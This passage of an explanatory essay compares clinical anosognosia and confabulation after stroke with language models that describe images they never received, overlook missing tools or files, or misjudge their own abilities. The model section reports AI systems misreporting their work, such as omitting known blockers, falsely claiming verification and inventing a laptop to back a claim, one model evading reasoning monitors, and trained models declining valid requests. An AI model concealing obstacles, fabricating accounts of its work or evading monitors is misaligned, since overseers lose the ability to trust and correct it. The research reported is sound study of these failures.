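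Marcel and colleagues asked patients to rate from 0 to 10 how well they could do each task, such as tying a knot, in their present state. Patients who overestimated their ability then tried the task and rated themselves again. If a patient says 9, fails, and then says 1, clinicians call this emergent awareness, meaning that the patient notices the deficit only when attempting the task. A patient who still says 9 has not recognised the deficit even after failing.

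Some patients may deny their paralysis but behave as if they knew about it, or admit to a weak hand but claim to manage all their daily activities. Awareness can also change within minutes. Different tests can therefore give different results for the same person, as is also true of confabulation tests.

### A woman who said she could walk

*Cognitive, social and emotional processes in unawareness of illness following stroke* (Besharati, 2015) describes ED, an 88-year-old retired factory worker. A stroke on the right side of her brain had left her unable to move her left arm or leg. A week later she knew who and where she was, though she was unsure of the month.

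When the examiner asked ED to touch the examiner's hand with her left hand, she said that she could move, but she did not move. Asked whether she had moved, she was silent for a while and then replied that the arm was weak but that she could move it. She also insisted that she had no problems walking. She accepted that she had had a stroke, but only because her doctors said so. "The doctors tell me I have had a stroke, they must be right," she said.

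At this stage, ED mostly avoided the questions or said nothing. Besharati notes that ED produced no florid confabulations or imaginary excuses. Weeks later, when ED still believed she could walk, she did offer explanations, such as that the staff had put bars on her bed to stop her getting out.

Another of Besharati's patients misjudged what she could do, as ED had, and also reported a movement that had not happened. In her first interview, three days after her stroke, she claimed to be moving her left arm. When Besharati said that it had not moved, she replied, "That's because you weren't paying attention, I just moved it now!"

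### A man who saw an exercise book

In Anton syndrome, examiners first have to establish that the patient is blind, because the patient will not say so. *Anton syndrome* (Romozzi, Lucioli and colleagues, 2022) describes an 83-year-old man who had suffered strokes in both occipital lobes, the visual areas at the back of the brain. His pupils reacted to light and his eyes moved normally. But he made no eye contact, did not react to a threatening movement towards his face, and could not see in any part of his visual field, although he claimed that he could. The pupil reaction shows that the eyes and the front part of the visual pathway still work and that the damage lies further back.

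Some of these patients describe what they believe they see. In *When visual metacognition fails*, Michel, Gao and colleagues (2024) report the case of a man whose examiner held up a comb. He described it as a small exercise book. The examiner asked whether the image might come from his memory rather than from a real exercise book. He answered, "I do see that there is an exercise book."

Other patients only deny that they are blind. When a doctor held up some fingers, one such patient said he could not attempt to tell how many there were, as a blind person reasonably would. But when the doctor reminded him that he had claimed to see well, he shouted that he could see well.

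Anton syndrome is rare, but perhaps less so among people who are blind from brain damage. Kertesz (2023), in *Anton, Balint, Charles Bonnet, and the Others*, reports it in about a quarter of such patients in one large series. Seneca wrote the earliest known description in the first century, about a woman in his household who suddenly went blind and kept asking to move because, she said, her rooms were too dark.

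### Why patients fail to notice

One explanation of denied paralysis comes from a standard model of movement control, in which the brain predicts the result of an intended movement and compares the prediction with feedback from the body and the eyes. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou (2010), in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, review studies that attribute anosognosia to a breakdown in this comparison. The patient intends to move an arm and the brain predicts the movement, but it fails to detect that the arm stayed still, so the patient feels that it moved.

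Two experiments support this. In one, patients drew lines with their healthy hand while trying to draw circles with the paralysed one. Their lines became oval, as healthy people's do when they move both hands, so the patients must still have been planning movements for the paralysed hand. In the other, patients watched a realistic artificial hand. They were more likely to report that the motionless hand had moved when they had intended to move it than when they expected someone else to move it.

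The explanation fits the woman who said she had "just moved" her arm better than it fits ED, who had no illusion of movement when the examiner challenged her about her leg. It also doesn't apply to blindness, which involves no intended movement.

Anton suggested that the intact parts of the brain had been disconnected from the damaged visual pathways, and that the speech areas might produce an invented reply when they received no visual information. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, apply the idea of disconnection to paralysis. One man's history shows that blindness alone is not enough to cause the denial. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes how a first stroke in both occipital lobes left him able to perceive only light, which he did not deny. He developed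 Anton syndrome after another stroke five years later, which may have cut further connections. Michel and colleagues object that a disconnection between vision and language could explain only what patients say. Patients with Anton syndrome do not show in other ways that they know they are blind.

A third proposal is that patients receive the evidence but do not revise their beliefs enough. In its simplest form,

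new belief = old belief + *w* × (evidence − old belief)

where *w* is the weight that the evidence receives, between 0 and 1. Suppose a patient rates her ability to clap at 9 out of 10, tries, and fails completely, so that the evidence is 0. With a weight of 0.5, her rating falls to 4.5 after one attempt and almost to zero after ten. With a weight of 0.05, it falls to about 8.6 after one attempt and is still 5.4 after ten. In the Bayesian version of this theory, the weight depends on how certain the patient is of the old belief compared with the new evidence. *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* tested it with a task in which 26 patients with right-sided strokes had to revise their beliefs about their movements.

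This proposal can explain slow recovery, and it applies to blindness as well as paralysis. But it does not explain why patients give the evidence so little weight, and the reason may not be purely cognitive. Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran told a patient with anosognosia that an injection, which was only salt water, would paralyse his left arm for a few minutes. The man then reported that the arm was not moving, although the same procedure had no such effect on his healthy right arm. He could evidently register that his left arm was still once he had a harmless reason for it. This was a single patient, but a failed comparison of intended and actual movement would not easily explain the result.

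Michel and colleagues begin by noting that unawareness of visual deficits is common. Studies have found that between 19% and 88% of patients with hemianopia, the loss of half the visual field, do not notice it. The range is probably wide partly because some studies tested patients sooner than others. In a study of 153 people with macular degeneration, an eye disease that destroys central vision, 56% were unaware of their blind spots, some of which were about as large as a hand at arm's length. Few of these people have a disorder of belief. Most have simply not noticed the deficit, and many patients with hemianopia accept it once a test demonstrates it.

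On this account, people do not perceive a gap in their vision directly. They have to form an expectation of what normal vision would be like, compare it with what they are receiving, and conclude from the mismatch that something is wrong with their eyes or brain. Unless all of this happens, they go on believing that their vision is fine. It can go wrong in several ways:

- The brain may fill the gap with its own images, and the patient may mistake them for sight. This would explain the exercise book.
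- The damaged area may also be the one that the patient needs in order to imagine normal vision, so no expectation forms. In a slow disease, the expectation may gradually adjust to the worsening vision.
- The patient may be unable to draw the right conclusion from the mismatch, for instance because of damage to the frontal lobes.

Images alone do not cause anosognosia. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have lost some or all of their sight and have vivid hallucinations, but they know their vision is impaired. Michel and colleagues therefore think that some patients with Anton syndrome have also lost the ability to tell their own images from perception.

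The account surprisingly predicts that a partial loss should be easier to notice than a complete one, because enough of the visual system survives to form an expectation. Several patients became aware of their deficit only as their sight began to return. One man who had lost all colour vision said that everything looked greyish and blamed the lighting, then realised what was wrong as colours came back over two months. The man with two strokes also fits the prediction, since he acknowledged his loss while he could still perceive light. But the patients whose sight returned may have noticed their deficit because time had passed or because other parts of the brain were healing too. The account also allows the process to fail in three places, so it can explain almost any patient after the fact. It is most convincing as an explanation of why ordinary, sane people overlook large gaps in their vision.

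### Watching oneself on video

If patients fail to notice their paralysis because their own intentions or expectations mislead them, seeing themselves from outside might help. In 2009, Fotopoulou and colleagues tried this with LM, a 76-year-old woman who denied that her left side was paralysed. They showed her a 90-second video of herself answering questions about it. LM immediately said that she had not been realistic, and she was still aware of the paralysis a month later.

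*Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) found only three studies of this method, with four patients in all.

| Patient | Effect of the video | Latest reported result |
|---|---|---|
| LM, 76 | Immediate recovery | Still aware after one month |
| ED, 88 | Improvement after each session, with relapses in between | Aware 25 days after the last session |
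| FG, 70 | Gradual improvement after one session | Still improved after 24 days |
| DT, in his fifties | Dramatic improvement | Unawareness returned |

LM might have recovered anyway. In a study that followed 58 stroke patients, 38% had anosognosia after three days, 18% after a week and 5% after six months. The results for ED and FG are harder to explain this way. On a ten-point scale of unawareness, ED's score for her arm fell from 8 to 4.5 after the first video, was back at 8 five days later, and fell to 1 after the second video. Her awareness of her leg did not improve until the examiner showed her a video about it.

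FG watched his video 89 days after his stroke, and three earlier assessments had shown no change. As he watched himself deny any problem but back and neck pain, he said, "I have to admit, the weakness is very bad." Two weeks later, his VATA-m score had fallen from 32 (severe) to 19 (moderate), so he was still partly unaware. ED and FG had both answered similar questions many times, so they may also have learned what to say.

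The effect does not always last. *Knowing and not knowing* (Allum, Whittaker and Green, 2025) reports that DT responded as dramatically as earlier patients had, but then became convinced again that he was not paralysed. New awareness can also be painful. ED cried after several sessions, and LM's depression score rose.

The video's success fits both explanations. Under the failed-comparison theory, it could work because patients watching a recording are not trying to move, so no intention interferes with what they see. But a recording is also unusually clear evidence, which might be enough to change a belief that ordinary failures to move had not changed.

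### Anosognosia without confabulation, and the reverse

In principle, anosognosia and confabulation can each occur without the other. A person might be unaware of a blind spot without inventing anything to fill it, or might know that their memory is poor and still give a false account of yesterday.

Anosognosia and confabulation are hard to tell apart in an interview, because a patient who is unaware of a deficit has to answer the examiner's questions with something false, such as "I can move my arm." If that counted as confabulation, everyone who denied a deficit aloud would have both symptoms by definition. It is more useful to check whether the patient adds anything to the denial, such as an object, an event or an excuse.

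By this standard, anosognosia without confabulation is well documented. The man who refused to guess the number of fingers is a clear case, and ED was close to one in her first week. Michel and colleagues add that patients who don't notice their hemianopia rarely confabulate, so there are probably many more such cases.

Patients with both symptoms are also easy to find, including the man with the exercise book and the woman who answered wrongly about the doctor's tie. Without being asked, LM described walking around the ward and washing and dressing herself. Excuses are a milder form of confabulation. *Visuospatial Neglect* describes patients who overlook everything on their left. When an examiner asks how they missed half of the targets on a page, some say they were tired or the task was boring.

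Confabulation with full awareness is much harder to document. The nearest cases are in *What is Mine?* (Invernizzi, Gandola and colleagues, 2013), which describes five patients who denied that a paralysed limb belonged to them but acknowledged that it was paralysed. They were aware of the paralysis, but their false belief was about whose limb it was. A closer counterpart would be a patient who volunteers false memories while recognising that their memory is unreliable, but clear descriptions of such a patient seem to be lacking.

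The evidence therefore shows that people can be unaware of a deficit without confabulating, but not that they can confabulate about their past while aware of their memory loss, which a double dissociation would also require. Clinicians also have to assess awareness of each deficit separately. FG denied his paralysis but complained about his back, and some patients acknowledge a paralysed leg but not a paralysed arm. A confabulating patient who admits to a weak leg may still be unaware of their memory loss.

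Large studies that measure both symptoms and correlate them also seem to be lacking. The closest substitute is the item on admitting to forgetting in the caregivers' questionnaire, which Rensen deleted. Besharati and colleagues describe one man with a severe head injury who confabulated and did not know that his memory was impaired. The interviewers encouraged him to talk about another injured man's memory problems. He gradually became more aware of his own and seemed to confabulate less in the interviews and in everyday life, though he may simply have been recovering.

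## Testing whether a model notices what it lacks

Neurologists have to establish that a patient's arm is paralysed before they can ask whether the patient knows about it. Researchers who study language models can skip this step because they can create the deficit themselves, by leaving out an image, disabling a tool or storing the model's weights at lower precision.

### Four measurements

A full test would check four things on the same set of questions:

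- whether the model fabricates
- whether it mentions the deficit unasked
- whether it reports the deficit when someone asks
- whether a probe can detect the deficit in its hidden states

The first two are easy to confuse, because a model that invents an answer usually doesn't mention that anything is missing. But a model can fabricate an answer, acknowledge what is missing, do both, or do neither. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an X-ray. The replies below are invented.

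| | Mentions the missing image | Does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricates | "No image came through. The X-ray shows a fracture of the left sixth rib." | "The X-ray shows a fracture of the left sixth rib." |
| Does not fabricate | "I can't see an image. Could you attach it again?" | "Ribs are the bones that break most often in chest injuries." |

The reply at the top right resembles that of the blind man who described a comb as an exercise book. The reply at the top left combines confabulation with full awareness, which clinicians have trouble documenting. This combination is at least possible in a language model, since nothing forces the second sentence of the reply to agree with the first. A reply such as "I can't see an image, but a rib fracture would be the likeliest" belongs at the bottom left, because it presents the diagnosis as a guess.

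The test also needs a control in which the image is present. Otherwise a model that always answered that the image was missing would get a perfect score.

### Missing images

Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for a model's confident description of an image it was never given. A reply counts as a mirage only if the model expresses no doubt and does not say that it is assuming an image. They tested models on 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent each question without any other instructions. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages over 60% of the time on average. Adding the kind of instructions researchers commonly use in evaluations raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

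The mirages contained specific details such as licence plates and expiry dates. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying the image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were both common results, but diseases together were more common than either. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the most frequent diagnoses. Someone whose photograph of a harmless mole failed to upload might therefore be told they have skin cancer.

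Models often chose the right answer without the image. On MicroVQA, a multiple-choice test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 44% of the questions correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Random guessing among five options would get about 20%. When a model describes an absent image and then answers correctly, the description is still a fabrication, because nothing the model received supports it. A test that scores only the final answer would not detect it.

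To compare mirages with ordinary guesses, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tested. On one covering 30 academic subjects, it did better without this prompt in 23 and worse in five. They conclude that the model works in two different ways, and that without the prompt it uses hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when guessing. This may be right, but the word "guess" could also have led the model to reason less carefully, and they did not examine its hidden states.

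Rates also depend heavily on the test. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test in which it had removed the images from a set of questions about scientific charts. Its older model o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. GPT-5 did far worse on the more varied questions that Asadi and colleagues used.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Detect Before You Leap* (June 2026), Miah, Haque and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3. They paired each question in turn with the right image, a wrong image of the same kind, a wrong image of a different kind, and a black rectangle. Their mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because they are shares of *all* inputs, including the quarter that had the right image. The highest possible rate was therefore 75%, and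 dividing by 0.75 gives the share of questions the models answered when they should have declined, which was between 76% and 100%. These figures cover wrong images as well as missing ones, so they are not evidence that mirages have become more common.

### What the model reports when asked

Miah and colleagues also tried a prompt that made each model both answer the question and label the image as related to it, unrelated or blank. Weaker models labelled most images as related. Stronger models partly corrected themselves. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, labelled 88.7% of all inputs correctly, so it mislabelled at most about 15% of the wrong and blank images. Under the ordinary prompt, it had answered at least 76% of the questions about such images.

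So this model could usually tell that an image was unsuitable, but rarely acted on that unless the prompt asked about the image. A test that recorded only unprompted replies would have greatly underestimated what the model could detect. However, the request for a label is also a hint, since it implies that some images may be unrelated.

The evidence from hidden states is less direct. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) asked the model each question with and without its image. If both replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply given with the image as mirage-like, on the assumption that the image had made no difference. If the model said without the image that it could not answer, they labelled the reply given with the image as genuine. They also reworded the questions slightly to find pairs that shared an image but received different labels.

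A linear probe given one reply at a time labelled 72% correctly for a 2-billion-parameter model and 61% for a 32-billion-parameter model, where chance is about 50%. Probes given the difference between the two members of a pair reached 92% and 77%, but someone checking a single reply would have no matching one to compare it with. The labels are also uncertain, since an image may only confirm what the question already suggested. These probes therefore detect something about whether a model relies on its image, but they don't show that the model registers when an image is missing.

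Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model forms a false internal image and answers from it, which would be the closer parallel to the man with the exercise book. In the other, it answers from the wording of the question without representing any image. They base this distinction on differences between benchmarks and leave a causal test to future work.

### Training a model to decline

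Why would a model describe an image it doesn't have? Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer a two-part explanation based on how developers train these models. First, a model that ignores images altogether may lose very little by doing so. Its extra loss in training, compared with the best possible model, is

*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

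Here *H*(*A* | *Q*) is the entropy of the answer when the model uses only the question, and *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) is the entropy when it also uses the image. Suppose the image always determines the answer to a yes-or-no question. A model that ignores the image then loses 1 bit of information if the wording gives no clue to the answer, but only 0.47 bits if the wording alone makes "yes" 90% likely.

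Second, the training questions normally come with the right image, so the model isn't shown what to do when the image is missing or wrong. It may then answer as if the most likely image were there. Images of diseases are common in medical collections, which would explain why answers about missing scans so often reported a disease.

In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues tested a remedy. They trained models on each question four times, once with its correct image and three times with an unsuitable one: a blank, a wrong image of the same kind, and a wrong image of a different kind. The correct response to an unsuitable image was to decline. In 15 training runs on ten models, the share of unsuitable images that produced mirages fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

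The trained models no longer produced mirages for blank images. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. Even people find these hard to judge. Two annotators who checked a sample of responses disagreed on 46 of the 140 involving such images, compared with 13 of the 140 involving blank ones.

As a side effect, the models sometimes declined questions about perfectly good images, at rates from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of the same model. A developer therefore could not know in advance whether the training would produce a slightly cautious model or one that declines a quarter of valid requests.

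The models seem to have learned more than a habit of refusing, because ordinary training to refuse did not have the same effect. The improvement also carried over to a benchmark not used in training, where mirages fell from 38% to 5% while accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point. The results support the second part of the explanation better than the first. When Ahmed and colleagues trained with the objective their theory recommends for making a model use its images, mirages stayed near their original level, and most of the improvement came from examples of when to decline.

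### Missing tools and files

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's recent models for a similar problem. In one, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the model's final message omits this. A separate test counts misleading statements in reports on coding tasks, such as a false claim to have verified the work.

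The two tests measure acknowledgement and fabrication separately, as the four-part design requires, but on different tasks. At the maximum reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing search tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra and misrepresented its coding work four times as often. Because Astra did better on both tests, this comparison provides no evidence that the two problems vary independently. OpenAI selected the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without its usual instructions against deception, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower.

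According to OpenAI's summary of its November tests, reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests "but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's release post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle and says that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

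A report can leave out a missing file without stating anything false. It could belong at the bottom right of the table of four combinations, with neither fabrication nor acknowledgement. But this is not necessarily equivalent to anosognosia without confabulation, because OpenAI describes the obstacles as *known*. A patient who knows that her arm is paralysed and chooses not to mention it does not have anosognosia. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the results under "Blocker Deception", which suggests concealment rather than unawareness.

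An examiner could try to tell whether the model was unaware of the problem or hiding it by asking, after it submits its report, whether anything blocked the work. If the model then names the missing file, it had the information and left it out. A denial is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost track of the problem or may still be hiding it. Reading the model's reasoning might help, but OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, so reasoning that doesn't mention the file is weak evidence that the model was unaware it was missing.

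### Weights at lower precision

In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) altered the models themselves, which is closer to a brain injury than withholding an image or file is. They used quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit weight 256, and a 4-bit weight 16. They compared 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

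Izawa and colleagues first asked each version whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantized, and how many bits its weights had. They used 240 variants of these questions, with the answer options in different orders. The 8-bit versions answered much as the 16-bit versions did. One 4-bit model answered more often that it was quantized, but others did not, and the results varied widely between quantization methods. The researchers attribute the changes at 4 bits to a general loss of performance.

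Next, they borrowed the idea of self-observation by video, and showed each model some of its own text before asking the questions again. This brought no consistent improvement. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since a video shows a motionless arm plainly, while the text hardly differed between versions. The results of several ways of telling the three versions apart make this clear:

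| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 33% correct |
| Probe on the generated text | Just under 40% correct |
| Probe on hidden states | Nearly 100% correct in the early and middle layers |
| Self-report after training, same quantization method | 100% correct |
| Self-report after training, unseen methods | 8-bit versions all answered "16-bit" |

For the text probe, Izawa and colleagues fed the text from each version into the 16-bit model and tried to classify the resulting hidden states. They also trained the 16-bit model to judge the text itself. It identified the 4-bit text more than 85% of the time when it could compare one text from each version, but named the right version about 38% of the time when it saw only one text.

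For the trained self-reports, Izawa and colleagues added one small set of extra weights to all three versions and trained it to give the correct number of bits. The prompt was the same each time, so the answer could come only from the hidden states. The reports became almost perfectly accurate within about 600 training steps, but they failed when the researchers quantized the models by other methods or changed a setting of the same method. The models had learned to recognise the traces of particular methods rather than low precision in general.

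This is the clearest case so far of a model's hidden states containing information that its reports leave out. Calling it "anosognosia" is more doubtful. Anosognosia is unawareness of a lost ability, whereas quantization is more like the injury that may cause the loss. A stroke patient who knows that her arm is paralysed is aware of her deficit, even if she has never heard of the blocked artery that caused it. If an 8-bit model writes about as well as the original, it may have no deficit to notice.

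A closer parallel would use questions that the 16-bit version answers correctly and the 4-bit version gets wrong. The examiner would ask the 4-bit version how likely it was to answer each one correctly. If its estimates fell along with its accuracy, it would be detecting the deficit, even if it could not report its reduced precision.

### Predictions of success

Researchers have already tested undamaged models in this way. The models' predictions can be good or bad in two respects. A model is overconfident if its average predicted chance of success is higher than its actual success rate. It discriminates well if it gives higher estimates to the tasks it goes on to solve than to those it fails.

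Suppose a model solves five of ten tasks. If it predicted a 90% chance of success on each task it solved and 80% on each it failed, its average prediction was 85%, which is 35 percentage points too high. It still ranked every success above every failure. A model that predicted 50% for all ten would show no overconfidence, but its predictions would not help anyone choose between tasks. The discrepancy scores that clinicians use for anosognosia mostly measure overconfidence.

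In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would succeed at. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Claude models. When failure was costly, the models' decisions about whether to attempt a task were roughly rational given their own estimates, but still poor because those estimates were too optimistic.

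Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks, the opposite of emergent awareness in patients. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

The wording of the question also matters. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill at a task, based on a description of it, predicted their success less reliably than their answers to individual questions did. A model was more likely to be right when it gave a probability close to 0 or 1, so a developer could have it abstain when the probability falls in between.

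Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, used a simpler test. A model first answers a difficult question, and then says "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knows how to solve it. Its score is

(correct answers with "yes" + wrong answers with "no") / all questions

This score has the same weakness as the discrepancy scores, because it depends on how well the model does the task. A model that solved 20% of the questions and always said "no" would score 80% without distinguishing the questions it could solve from those it couldn't. The benchmark combines this test with 14 others. The best of the 18 models tested, most of them from 2025 or earlier, slightly outscored the three groups of people who took a shortened version. Most models scored well below people on the parts about metacognition and self-awareness.

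A model may predict its own behaviour accurately by drawing on what it knows about AI assistants in general, rather than on knowledge of itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they did. A model's own answers predicted its behaviour with a score of 0.24, while the average of other models' answers about *themselves* predicted it with a score of 0.35. Averaging removes some random error, which gives the other models an advantage. But each model's answers also predicted the other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own, with a difference of only 0.02. Larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but not at identifying which tendencies were their own.

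Researchers disagree about whether training can change this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the dispute. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. They concluded that a model has privileged access to its own internal states. Song and colleagues replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model is most similar to itself. They found no advantage in self-prediction beyond the effect of this similarity.

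### Telling the model about the deficit

Patients with hemianopia often accept their deficit once they are shown it, but patients with Anton syndrome keep insisting that they can see. If "anosognosia" in a model is to mean more than failing to notice a deficit, the model should similarly resist correction.

For missing inputs, most of the evidence suggests that models can acknowledge the problem when it is pointed out. GPT-5.1 answered differently once it was told that there was no image, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B recognised most unsuitable images when the prompt asked about them. Sethi and colleagues likewise found no dishonest responses when a tool openly reported an error. On Bisiach's scale, admitting a deficit only when asked scores 1, which is below some researchers' threshold for anosognosia. By that standard, the stronger models' mirages look more like unnoticed hemianopia than Anton syndrome.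 The weaker models, which called most images related even when asked, are better candidates for Anton syndrome.

Overconfidence about abilities may be harder to correct. Barkan and colleagues found that after failing at tasks earlier in the same conversation, some models became less overconfident and made better decisions, but others did not.

None of these experiments quite reproduces the confrontation that clinicians use. GPT-5.1 received the warning before it answered, so it had not yet given a false description. A model that has already described a fracture might behave differently. For instance, OpenAI's o3 invented a laptop to support its earlier claim that it had run some code, though the user had not contradicted it.

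A closer test would wait until the model had produced a mirage and then tell it that no image had arrived. It would need a control, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. In the control, the examiner attaches an image, lets the model describe it, and then falsely says that none arrived. The useful score is the difference between the two:

*S* = *P*(withdraws description | image missing) − *P*(withdraws description | image present)

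A model that withdrew its description 95% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second would score only 0.05. It would mostly be deferring to the user, much as ED accepted that she had had a stroke because her doctors said so. Rates of 95% and 10% would give a score of 0.85 and suggest that the model had checked the claim against its input. The examiner should also ask about the image again later in the conversation, since a patient such as DT can accept a deficit and then become convinced again that nothing is wrong.

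## Where the clinical comparison fails

Researchers who test models for unawareness have to replace parts of a clinical examination, for instance by using a missing image in place of blindness. A patient's past and beliefs are harder to replace, because a model has no earlier life to misremember and may not believe anything it writes.

### Questions about things that do not exist

A model that invents an answer seems to be filling a gap in its knowledge. But most confabulating patients fill only some kinds of gaps, and they rarely answer questions about invented people, places and words.

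Models often answer such questions readily, as Llama 3 8B did when it listed the symptoms of an invented disorder. In *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, Hilarius Bookbinder asked the chatbot Grok to explain "13 monkeys in a blender", a phrase the blogger had just made up. Grok treated it as a little-known idiom that "could be interpreted" as describing a chaotic situation. This is a milder error than inventing symptoms because Grok hedged its interpretation.

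Some models decline to answer, especially when an instruction permits it. The patients in the 1996 study had no such permission, so a fair comparison would not give it to the models either.

The best reply to this objection is that models resemble only momentary confabulation, the kind that questions elicit. In 2023, *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* pointed out that questions can provoke confabulations and applied the term to references that ChatGPT had invented. Nahum and colleagues found a correlation between answering fake questions and momentary confabulation, which seems to support this reply, but the correlation depended heavily on the man who said he was a spy.

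The subject matter differs too. The patients in that study mostly confabulated about their own lives, whereas models usually fabricate general facts, much as a student does when guessing in an exam.

### A past to confuse with the present

The woman with the suitcase had once had a small child to feed, but she was mistaken about when. A model has its training data and the text of the current conversation, but it has no past of its own that a memory could belong to.

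Outdated information is a possible substitute. A model whose training data end in 2025 may name an official who has since left office, much as the woman acted on a duty that had ended. But the model may never have received the newer information, whereas people repeatedly told the woman that her children had grown up. The parallel would be closer if the model had access to both the old and the new information.

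In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of values in which later entries replaced earlier ones, then asked for the latest. For example, a record might give a patient's blood pressure as 120, then 135, then 128, making 128 the right answer. As the number of updates grew, the wrong answers shifted from recent values to much older ones, and eventually to some that had never appeared. Psychologists call this proactive interference, meaning that old information gets in the way of new. *Learning to Forget* (2026) reports that telling models to ignore the old values helped only marginally.

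*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared proactive interference, in which old information gets in the way of new, with retroactive interference, in which new information gets in the way of old. All 39 models had more trouble with proactive interference, the reverse of the usual finding in people. Under 1% of values were invented, so the models' errors were mostly real values from the wrong time.

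Proactive interference is the best substitute so far for confusion in time, but it doesn't pick out a special kind of fabrication, because healthy people and every model in the comparison showed it too. Reality filtering, by contrast, is supposed to fail in some amnesic patients and work in others whose memory is just as poor. The models' errors were also answers to direct questions, so they count as provoked under the trigger criterion.

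A model can also lose track of who said what. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six open models word pairs. Sometimes the user supplied both words, and sometimes the model had to make up the second. The model then judged where the second word had come from. (Psychologists call this ability reality monitoring. Despite the name, it is different from reality filtering, which concerns whether a memory applies *now*.)

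The models recognised their own words every time when they were asked immediately. When they were asked only after a series of 10 or 20 pairs, without feedback, they correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. The average, 57%, is not much better than guessing, and the difference suggests that the models tended to credit the user. Llama 3.3 70B did considerably better than the rest.

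A model could mistake its own fabrication for something the user had said, which could explain how one fabrication leads to another. But this is confusion about who said something rather than when, and healthy people also tend to attribute words they imagined to someone else.

### A two-run test for models

The most direct way to look for a failure of reality filtering would be to give models Schnider's two-run picture test. No published study seems to have done this, although two have used related tasks.

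Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, had models study a list of facts about which person was in which place, then judge whether given facts had been on it. When each person and place appeared in more facts, the models still recognised almost all the facts they had studied but accepted more false combinations. More false positives with the same number of hits would raise a temporal context confusion score. But here the confusion came from overlapping content, and there was no second run.

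Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave the small model Qwen3-8B a series of 400 records and asked it to flag any whose code had already appeared. Across 20 series, it wrongly flagged 1 of 3,860 new codes in the first half and 39 of 3,740 in the second. Although its errors increased, the model was not mistaking an old appearance for a current one, because the codes it wrongly flagged had never appeared before.

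A two-run version of Schnider's test could use words instead of drawings and keep his scoring. Suppose a model recognises all 40 repetitions in each run, with no false positives in the first run and 30 in the second. Its score would be 30/40 − 0/40 = 0.75, well above the 0.3 that separated Schnider's early groups of patients.

A high score on a two-run test could still mean either that the model confused the runs or that it slipped back into the rule for the first run. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) reports a similar drift in a task where models had to say whether each item matched the one two steps earlier. One model gradually began comparing each item with the one just before it, and its own errors made further drift more likely. When Serval repeated the rule before every item, recognition errors appeared in every series within 25 steps, so starting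 the second run with a few correct answers may be a safer way to prevent drift.

Researchers could try to produce the deficit in a model. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found that two Llama 3 models relied mainly on a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, to judge the order of passages. Removing or amplifying the time signal in this head substantially changed their accuracy. If removing it also raised a model's score on the second run without impairing its performance on the first, the model would have something like a failure of reality filtering. The comparison would be stronger if an agent with the same change also began to act on outdated entries in its own records.

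### Lost abilities and missing ones

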